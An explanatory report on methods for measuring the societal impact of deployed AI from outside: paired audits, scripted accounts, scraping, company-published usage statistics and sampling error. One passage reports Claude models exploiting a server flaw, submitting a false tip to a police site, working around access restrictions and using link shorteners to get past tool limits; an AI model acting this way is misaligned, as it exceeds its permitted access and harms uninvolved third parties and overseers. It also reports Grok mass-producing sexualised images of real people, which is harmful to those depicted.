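# Measuring the societal impact of AI without the cooperation of the companies that deploy it

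## What outsiders can and cannot see of an AI product

A company that deploys a chatbot keeps detailed records of its use, called telemetry, including the prompts people type, the replies, the times, the model version and the clicks. Researchers, regulators and journalists would learn a great deal from telemetry about how AI products affect people, but the deploying company decides who sees it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its August 2026 report *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that data on real use are "concentrated in a handful of labs".

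Outside measurement is the study of a deployed AI product without the company's consent or help. Outsiders can write software that poses as a user, collect what the product leaves on the public web, ask users for their chat histories, find third parties that hold usage records, or look for effects in statistics on jobs, schools and health. Some laws, especially the EU's Digital Services Act, now also require certain companies to share part of their data. Each method gives a partial view, and how much the missing part matters depends on the question being studied.

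### Four things to measure

Someone who speaks of measuring AI's impact may have any of four things in mind.

| What one wants to know | Records that would answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the product, how often and for what | Account and usage logs | The deploying company; survey firms, for a sample |
| What the product says | Conversations, with the model version | The deploying company; each user, for their own |
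| What people do with the replies | Sent emails, submitted essays, published code, decisions at work | Users, employers, schools, websites |
| What changes in society | Employment, wages, exam results, health and court records | Statistical offices, public bodies, firms |

The deploying company's advantage is greatest in the second row and shrinks further down. The company knows what its model said, but it does not see the email go out or the patient cancel the appointment unless the user comes back and types it in. Even the first row is difficult, because an account does not include the user's job title. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, the latest in a series on how people use Claude, discusses high-wage tasks at nights and weekends but notes that the jobs of the people making the requests cannot be conclusively identified. The report also notes that Anthropic had lacked visibility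 into Claude's effects outside user sessions. To address this, Anthropic surveyed users, which outsiders can do too. It then linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to samples of their actual sessions, which outsiders cannot do.

The quantities in different rows are easy to confuse. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a drug dose, 1% of them get a dangerous answer, and 5% of those act on it. Then 500 people have taken a dangerous dose. A tester who poses as a user can estimate the 1%, but without the other two figures cannot tell whether five people or 50,000 have taken a dangerous dose. Readers cannot tell either if the company publishes only the number of people who asked.

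### From housing testers to platform audits

People were testing institutions from outside, by posing as ordinary applicants, long before the internet. In a paired-tester study of housing, two people with matched incomes and stories, one Black and one white, visit the same agent and ask about the same flat. One pair proves little, because the agent may have had a bad day or the flat may have been taken between visits. Over hundreds of pairs, a consistent difference in what agents tell Black and white testers is hard to explain except by race. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran such a study across 40 metropolitan areas in 1977.

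Economists adapted the design to hiring, using written applications instead of actors. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs bearing randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The employers did not consent to the study or open their files. The researchers controlled the CVs, recorded the responses, and repeated the process enough times that chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

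Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, carried this tradition over to internet platforms. An audit, in this sense, is a planned series of tests or observations that show how a system behaves in use. They sorted audits into five designs:

- a code audit, in which researchers read the program itself;
- a noninvasive user audit, in which they ask users what they did and saw;
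- a scraping audit, in which software sends repeated queries and collects the results;
- a sock puppet audit, in which software runs accounts that imitate users;
- a crowdsourced audit, in which real people act as the testers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021). Its list is similar to the earlier one but adds the API audit, in which researchers query a system through its programming interface (API) instead of the consumer app.

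Both lists date from a time when people worried about search results, prices and feeds, and most of their methods measure what a system shows or says, the second row of the table. Surveys can capture somewhat more. Measuring effects on work or health requires methods from economics and epidemiology, which need no contact with the AI product.

### Why a chatbot is harder to observe than a feed

Social media feeds are hard to study, but many of their posts are public, so a researcher who finds a harmful post can link to it, count its shares and track its spread. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader. If it goes badly, outsiders won't know unless that person publishes it, and people tend to publish the funny or shocking ones.

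A chatbot's replies to the same prompt also vary, because they are generated partly at random. If a prompt draws a harmful reply one time in a hundred, a tester who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the harmful reply (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 tries to bring that chance down to 5%. Those 300 tries cover only one prompt, and users write millions of different ones.

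The company can replace the model, or edit the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, without telling anyone. A tester who finds different behaviour in June than in March then has to work out whether the product changed or the difference arose by chance.

A model's behavior also depends on the product around it. For its June report, Anthropic had a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) rate how much Claude decided for itself in each session, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, averaged 0.37 points higher than those in its chat app and its office agent, Cowork. When both groups used the same class of model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. People also work differently in these products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the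 median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A researcher who sends single prompts through an API therefore imitates some users well but hardly imitates others.

Businesses use the API to build models into their own services, such as a help desk or a tool that ranks job applicants. The business and the model's developer hold the records of that use, and the customer or applicant may never learn which model was involved, or that there was one. No app store or public page lists these uses.

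Outsiders can see even less of how AI companies use AI internally, and that use is extensive. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic is the only source for that ratio. Employees themselves can no longer follow everything, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

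In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of conduct by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail for that reason.

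One of the affected organisations, the Philadelphia police, commented publicly. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the police's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic notified them on October 7, two days before the report came out. The police therefore held the evidence for 81 days with no way to recognise it. A website's log may show that a form came in, but not that an AI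 model wrote it or whose model it was, so only Anthropic could link the tip to Claude.

The company's own view also has gaps. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude broke into real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found them in August because they were assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but outsiders have to take that result on trust.

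### What companies publish about themselves

AI companies release figures on use that draw on far more conversations than any outsider could collect. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *How people are using ChatGPT* what it called the largest study to date of consumer use of its chatbot. It now publishes such data regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, 2026, covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, broken down by topic, region, age group and type of first name. The Anthropic Economic Index is the counterpart for Claude, and Anthropic dates the last update of its dashboard to June 26, 2026.

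The companies disclose some of the limits of their data. OpenAI's series covers only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out enterprise customers and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the series therefore probably understates business and technical use. The age figures cover only users who gave an age. The company does not collect gender, so it guesses it from first names and excludes names that are not typically masculine or feminine. Anthropic says its survey does not represent the general population. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees.

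The labels are a harder problem, because a model assigns them and nobody reads the conversations. *ChatGPT’s most searched* (2025), a Washington Post article carried in The Nightly, reported that 0.4% of the conversations in the 2025 study concerned "games and role play", a category that included users who treated the chatbot as a girlfriend. Let *p* be the true share of such conversations, *s* the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the fraction of all other conversations that it puts in the category by mistake. The published share is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). A figure of 0.4% fits a true share of 0.4% and a perfect classifier. It fits equally well a true share of 2% and a classifier that catches one such conversation in five with no false positives, or a true share of zero and a classifier that mislabels one conversation in 250. To choose between these, a reader would need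 the classifier's error rates on the ChatGPT conversations, which can't be measured without access to those conversations.

Some of the published patterns are believable because they match known routines. In Anthropic's data, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and recipe requests peaked at 6 p.m. A classifier that labeled conversations at random would not produce these patterns. But tax questions and recipe requests are easy to label. Researchers can't use timing in the same way to check whether a conversation shows emotional dependence or how much a user delegated to the AI, which are the labels people dispute.

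Earlier editions of the Economic Index used seven-day samples, whereas the June 2026 edition samples continuously and uses a new classifier for what each conversation produced. A difference between editions may come from a change in the users or in the method. The company also chooses which questions to study. It can publish the hour at which people ask for sleep advice and leave out a topic that would embarrass it, and readers can't tell whether it withheld a topic or was not interested in it. Comparing the company's figures with chat histories that users donate provides a partial check.

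### Research by permission

An obvious remedy is for companies to give independent researchers access. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, recommends that AI companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Social media companies had already tried this on a large scale, and the result is the best evidence of what cooperation can and cannot achieve.

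For the 2020 US election, Meta opened Facebook and Instagram to a team of academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose 15 more researchers to join them. The first four papers, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*, used data from September to December 2020. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes three of the experiments: one removed reshared posts from users' feeds, one replaced the ranked feed with posts in reverse chronological order, and one cut posts from like-minded sources by a third. No outsider could have run any of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and workflow.

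Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison evaluated the project's rigour as its observer. He found the studies trustworthy and carefully checked, but concluded in a *Science* article that the project was not a model for future work because the academics had "independence by permission". He discusses the article in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

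A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper comparing Facebook's ranked feed with the chronological one, though done with the company's permission, had not accounted for temporary emergency changes to the ranking. Facebook made these changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. University College Dublin, where the senior author now works, puts the number of these "break glass" changes at 63, beginning around the start of November, in the middle of the study period. They reduced the amount of untrustworthy news users saw. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed therefore contained less of it than usual, and a reader could come away believing that Facebook's ordinary algorithm holds misinformation down.

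*Science* published an editorial on the dispute and a letter in reply from the original authors. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner recalled in Courthouse News that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, which is compatible with Meta's account. The experiment is still valid as a comparison of two feeds during those weeks, but it does not establish how they compare in ordinary times. Only Meta could rerun it under its normal settings.

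The closest equivalent in AI is a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford, using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups set their own questions and may publish results that Anthropic dislikes, though Anthropic kept the right to review them for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that could help people break its rules. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

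Yet the researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received the percentages. Because the wording of a question can distort the categories, they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which is less casual than WildChat, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. The company also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up under 5% of the categories in each study, and it told the researchers which ones it had changed and why. It has invited other researchers to register interest but has not yet decided how many studies it will support, or what kind.

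## Scripted accounts and automated questioning

The housing testers of 1977 had to visit agents in person, but on a website or in an app, a program can play the customer through a scripted account, or sock puppet. The program watches videos, follows people or types questions, and stores the product's responses. Researchers decide what each account does, so they know how two accounts differed when the product treats them differently. They rarely know this about two real people. Most disputes about the method are about how much it matters that no real person is using the product. Many companies' terms of service also forbid such accounts.

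### The steps of an audit

A group testing whether chatbots mislead voters has to decide which users to imitate, since a Swiss pensioner with a free account and a Texan subscriber who has used the chatbot daily for a year may get different answers to the same question. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested how four assistants answered questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led the test and chose the free versions at their default settings, because most people probably use those.

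Then the group needs prompts, which it can sample from real use or write itself. The EBU and the BBC took their 30 main questions from real audience searches. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, writes templates with a blank to fill, such as the name of a political party. Its *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines* (2024) describes how 119 English templates, a list of 512 names and topics, and machine translation produced 11,164 prompts for five countries and five languages. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Templates take little effort, but each one reflects a researcher's idea of how a voter talks.

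If the audit compares two groups of users, their prompts should differ only in the feature under study, which is hard to achieve. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with "translations" into standard American English. The translators had also tidied the punctuation and removed swear words, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the translation. A model that responds badly to the original may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead generated new text and used it to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

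Auditors keep the language, country and browser settings the same throughout, and enter each prompt in a new conversation so that one answer can't affect the next. They often test chatbots without logging in. This keeps account history from affecting the answers, but it also means they are measuring answers to a new user's first question rather than the twentieth turn of a long conversation with an assistant that remembers the user. Feeds, by contrast, respond to what an account has watched or followed, so researchers have to give the account a history before they can measure anything.

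Because replies vary by chance, the software asks each question several times. People then label the replies according to a codebook, a document that defines each label and gives examples. AI Forensics recommends that a second person review every label. In the EBU test, 271 journalists rated the replies without knowing which assistant had written them.

Larger audits use a model to do the labelling, and its labels have to be checked against people's. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations with five models to see how often the models use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. A model played the user, prompted to write in one of 15 styles such as argumentative or venting. Two people labelled 53 replies, and the team then chose the labelling model that best matched them. Agreement between the two people, corrected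 for chance, was 0.85 with all labels pooled but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they often disagreed about the rarer techniques. The labelling model found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. That figure is not very informative by itself, but the same kind of labelling found a technique in 63% of 372 replies that people had written on Reddit to the same questions.

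### What bots on social media taught auditors

Researchers learned much of this by studying social media feeds. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of bots it had set up to watch TikTok, each programmed to linger on videos about particular subjects. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes one bot that lingered on sad videos and was receiving a flood of depressing ones in under half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such "rabbit hole". Outsiders could not tell whether TikTok had changed in the intervening months or the two teams' bots had behaved differently.

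Even if both teams had found the rabbit hole, they still wouldn't have known what a real person with the same interests would have watched without TikTok's suggestions. Research on YouTube had run into the same difficulty. Bots that blindly followed recommendations ended up with politically slanted ones, while studies that tracked real viewers found no general drift towards radical videos over time. The bot studies involved no real users, and researchers who track viewers can't see which recommended videos those viewers ignored.

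Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. They started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and picked 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 mostly far-right. For each history they ran four bots. All four watched the same first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had identical evidence about their tastes. After that, one bot went on to the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top video in the sidebar, the third took a random one from the sidebar, and the fourth took a random one from the homepage. The team then scored how partisan the videos were and calculated

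user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendations supplied.

The result was positive under all three rules, meaning that the bots that followed the algorithm ended up with less partisan content than the person, the opposite of what would happen if the algorithm were pulling people to extremes. The differences were small for centrist histories and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, so the recommendations were on average milder than what these people chose for themselves. Because identical bots received somewhat different suggestions, the team repeated the experiment about 2.6 times per history, for 1,304 runs in all. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar dropped the far-right material within about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer.

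This is strong evidence that YouTube, since it changed its algorithm in 2019, does not push passive viewers to the far right. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm does not influence people's tastes, because the real viewers had chosen videos with YouTube's suggestions on the screen, perhaps for years, and the formula counts any taste they acquired that way as their own preference. The partisanship score is also coarse, because every video from a channel gets the same one.

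A bot that always clicks the top video doesn't behave much like a person. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4o, make the choices instead. They built 14 personas from US census data and the Pew Research Center's nine political types, which run from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to the "Progressive Left". They ran 80 accounts on X for each persona, 1,120 in total, from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. For every post, GPT-4o decided in character whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts never posted. Each had four sessions a day in the algorithmic For You feed and four in the Following feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order.

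| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Relative change in the For You feed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |

These averages combine different results for left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The For You feed showed left-leaning personas 80% more toxic posts than their Following feed did, but showed right-leaning personas no more than theirs did. It also showed right-leaning personas 17% fewer left-leaning posts, and left-leaning personas 22% more right-leaning posts. This tilt to the right matches the company's own research. In 2021 Twitter (now X) published an experiment on several million users, which found that its algorithm favoured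 right-wing parties in six of seven countries, including the US.

The more original part of the study is the comparison within each persona. Of the 80 accounts, 20 kept the persona's own profile, 20 showed X a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a name that suggested a different gender. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so a "progressive" account that appeared to be 25 judged posts in the same way as one that appeared to be 55, and any systematic difference between their feeds came from X's response to the stated age. Comparing real people, or bots with a separate script for each type, would not isolate that response, because their behaviour changes along with their age.

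Averaged over all personas, the profile changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 13, and their directions varied. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory. If these effects are real, an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against one group because another group gets the opposite treatment.

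GPT-4o may imitate the personas poorly. This hardly affects the comparison within personas, since GPT-4o plays the same persona on both sides. It has more effect on the figures in the table, because if GPT-4o likes more angry posts than a real conservative would, X will show the account more of them. The accounts were also new, and the weeks after a presidential election are not typical.

### Chatbots on elections

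In October 2023, AI Forensics asked Bing Chat, now Microsoft Copilot, about the elections in Germany and Switzerland, and 30% of the answers contained factual errors. AI Forensics did this work largely by hand and later built the template system to test at scale.

By the 2024 elections, the companies had begun to block answers. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, sent Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini prompts in ten languages about that year's European Parliament and US presidential elections, looking for cases in which the chatbot returned a standard refusal instead of an answer. To find out what triggered a refusal, they changed one element of a prompt at a time, for instance "EU election" to "US election", and sent each version several times. They found major inconsistencies between languages, so whether a voter got an answer depended partly on the language of the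 question.

Error rates can mislead when a chatbot refuses to answer. A chatbot that declines every question about an election makes no factual errors, but it also doesn't tell people where to vote. An audit that reports only errors will show an improvement even if the company has only blocked the topic. AI Forensics therefore counts errors, evasions and correct answers separately.

### Chatbots on the news

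The EBU and BBC test is one of the largest cross-country tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and some problem in 81%. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which was missing, was unverifiable or did not support the claim in 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and some answers had both problems. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Sourcing accounted for most of that gap.

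Several features of the design affect how well these figures represent ordinary use. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. The raters work for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names protects the ranking of the four from favouritism, but strict marking could still raise the overall 45%.

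The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier round to 37% in this one. Part of that fall may be due to a change in the questions. The organisers had so many partners to coordinate that they had to set the questions further in advance than before. As a result, fewer questions covered fast-moving stories, which the EBU names as a known weakness of the assistants.

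The figures are also old for this subject. When the test ended, free ChatGPT users got GPT-4o by default, and by October 2025 they got a version of GPT-5. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That year, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's news survey said they used chatbots for news.

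Chatbots have done better in more recent tests, though these tests measure different things. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions built on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. A chatbot can be good at spotting a planted falsehood and still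 cite the wrong article for a true claim, so the NPR test does not show that the problems of 2025 have gone away.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim on the sensitive civic topics. The errors were more mundane, with chatbots giving outdated figures as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four. Daily repetition helps to distinguish intermittent faults from lasting ones, which a test on a single day can't do.

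Researchers testing how a chatbot treats children need the paired design that Morosini and colleagues used on X, where all the personas were adults. They would open accounts in pairs, give one an adult's birth date and the other a 14-year-old's, and send both the same prompts in the same order. Running only the child accounts can show that a product gives dangerous advice to a declared minor, but not whether the company's protections for minors have any effect, because an adult might have received the same reply. If the company estimates age from how people write, prompts in an adult researcher's style may make the "child" look like an adult with a false birth date, and the test will then understate the protection that real children get. Researchers could check for this by adding a second set of prompts written the way teenagers write.

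### The API and the app

Sending 10,000 prompts through an API is much easier than sending them through a consumer app, and many researchers use the API. This tests the model itself rather than the product built around it that the public uses. Harvey and colleagues explain that a company turns a model into a chatbot by adding standing instructions, further training on examples, and filters that check inputs and outputs. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, and some carry over facts about the user from earlier conversations.

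Any of these can change the result of an audit. Researchers concluded from the code of Copilot's web page that Microsoft had added a separate layer in May 2024 that blocked replies on elections. Somebody who tested only the underlying model could have missed this, even though Copilot now refused election questions from voters that it had previously answered, correctly or not. Search matters just as much for news. Without it, a model can only answer from its training data, so an API test of the EBU's questions without search would have measured something close to recall of that data. An API user also usually names a model and keeps getting it, while the app's default model changes without any action by the user, as ChatGPT's did between June and October 2025.

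The same problem arose earlier in studies of feeds. AlgorithmWatch noted that bots are far easier to run in a browser than in a phone app, but most people use these services on their phones, where the recommendations may differ.

The gap between the app and the API varies by product. To measure it, researchers send a few hundred prompts to both in the same week, repeat each prompt, mix the replies together and have people label them without knowing which source each came from. They have to compare the results question by question, because two versions can each fail on 20% of questions but on different ones, which makes the API a poor guide to the app. The result no longer holds once the company changes either version.

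Sometimes it is better to test a copy of the product, meaning the same model with instructions and tools that the researchers supply themselves to imitate the product. This is reasonable when the question is about the models, as in the persuasion study, where Poungpeth and colleagues gave all five the same short instructions. It is also the responsible choice when the live product can do things like send emails or fill in forms, because a test may then involve strangers, as happened with the Philadelphia police. But a copy can't support a claim such as "this company's customers get wrong advice 15% of the time" unless the researchers have compared it with the live product on at least a sample of harmless prompts.

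### Why 2,000 replies may count as 190

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 100 questions, 20 times each, and 20% of the 2,000 replies are bad. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), gives 1.8 percentage points. That is far too small, because the formula assumes the 2,000 replies are independent. The chatbot repeatedly gets some hard questions wrong and almost never gets others wrong, so the researchers learn much less from the second reply to a question than from the first.

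The within-question correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the replies to one question are. At ρ = 0 the replies to a question are no more alike than replies to different questions, and at ρ = 1 they are all good or all bad. Take ρ = 0.5. If one reply to a question is bad, the chance that another reply to it is bad too is then 60%; if the first is fine, the chance is 10%. For *m* replies per question, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

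design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5.

The 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 190 independent ones (2,000 / 10.5). The margin of error becomes 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 190), or about 5.7 points. If an audit found that errors fell from 20% to 17%, the difference would be smaller than this margin and could be noise.

Repeating the same 100 questions more times barely helps, since even unlimited repeats would leave a margin of about 5.5 points. Adding questions helps much more. Asking 400 questions five times each also produces 2,000 replies, but the margin drops to 3.0 points. Many repeats are worthwhile only for finding out how often one particular prompt goes wrong.

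The EBU figures allow a rough check of this effect in a real study. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 9% on the question of how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup to 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war. The EBU published rates for the six best and six worst questions. If the rates for the other 18 are spread evenly in between, ρ is only about 0.045. But each question had about 90 answers, so the design effect is still about 5, and the margin of error on the overall rate is nearly 4 percentage points instead of 1.7. The ranking of the assistants is more reliable, because all four answered the same questions and a hard question counted against each of them. Answers also cluster by rater, because each journalist judged about ten of the main answers and a severe journalist would rate all ten more harshly.

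Morosini and colleagues allowed for clustering by resampling the 14 personas, not the posts, when they calculated the interval for toxic posts. The interval is therefore wide, from 14% to 70%, even though their accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

### Which questions people really ask

Even with these corrections, the method's main limit is that an audit shows only how a product responds to the prompts the auditors chose. How often real users encounter the same behaviour depends on how often they send such prompts, and scripted accounts provide no information about that.

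The EBU's two extreme questions show how much the rate of problems depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten of the news questions people ask were as easy as the one about the World Cup and the rest as hard as the one about the trade war, about 13% of answers would have a significant problem other than sourcing. With the proportions reversed, the same chatbot would have such problems in 44% of its answers. Results from audits that set out to provoke failures are even further from ordinary use. One harmful reply that other researchers can reproduce is enough to prove that a safeguard fails, and a company can fix it on that evidence, but a 50% failure rate on prompts written to cause failure is almost no evidence of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

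Hosseinmardi and colleagues could close this gap on YouTube. Mostly far-right histories made up 93 of the 125 they tested but only 1.12% of those in their sample of heavier viewers, so they could say how rare the people with the largest effects were. To weight their prompts in the same way, chatbot auditors need to find out what people type in ordinary use.

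## Scraping public posts, outputs and text

Some of what people type into chatbots is public. On the social network X, anyone can write @Grok in a post and get a public reply, in text or a picture, from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Most chatbots let users share a conversation through a web link. People also describe on forums how chatbots have helped or harmed them. The largest source is text that people write with a chatbot's help and then publish or send to a public body, usually without mentioning the chatbot.

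Researchers either scrape this material, using software that saves what a website or app displays, or buy it through the site's API. Unlike a scripted account, a scraper records what real people chose to do. It misses whatever they kept private, and researchers have to work out how that differs from what is public.

Buying the data has become expensive. Burnat and Davidson found in *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) that X ended free access in February 2023 and by 2024 charged researchers $100 a month for 10,000 posts, or $5,000 for two million. Reddit began charging in July 2023, at about $12,000 a year for researchers. Sites also sue or block people who scrape them. Oliver Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on AI-generated sexual images. EU law gives some researchers a right to public data, but the journalists who examined the most Grok images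 got their data from a commercial analytics company.

### Counting Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users have Grok edit any picture on the site with one click. Users began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photos, and interest jumped on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

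Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* without filtering for content, and used Google's Gemini model to record whether each showed a person and, if so, the person's apparent age and gender and how much clothing they wore. Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images for *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and labelled them with an AI tool.

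| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The shares are closer than they look because the groups counted different things. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. The Center also counted men and children, and it used the broadest definition, which covered sexual positions and imagery of sexual fluids as well as underwear and swimwear. All three shares include swimwear, and none of the groups published a figure without it, so the shares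 will seem too high to anyone who does not regard a bikini picture as sexual.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a fourth count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January. The newspaper's total of 1.8 million averages about 8,300 an hour, and the Center's total averages about 11,400. The counts cover different days and use different definitions, but all of them come to thousands of images an hour.

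### From 20,000 images to three million

The Center's tool labelled 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. To get totals, the Center multiplied the shares by the number of images Grok had posted in the 11 days, which it gives as 4.6 million. Its published results imply a more exact figure of about 4.62 million:

sexualised images = 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million

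sexualised images of children = 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

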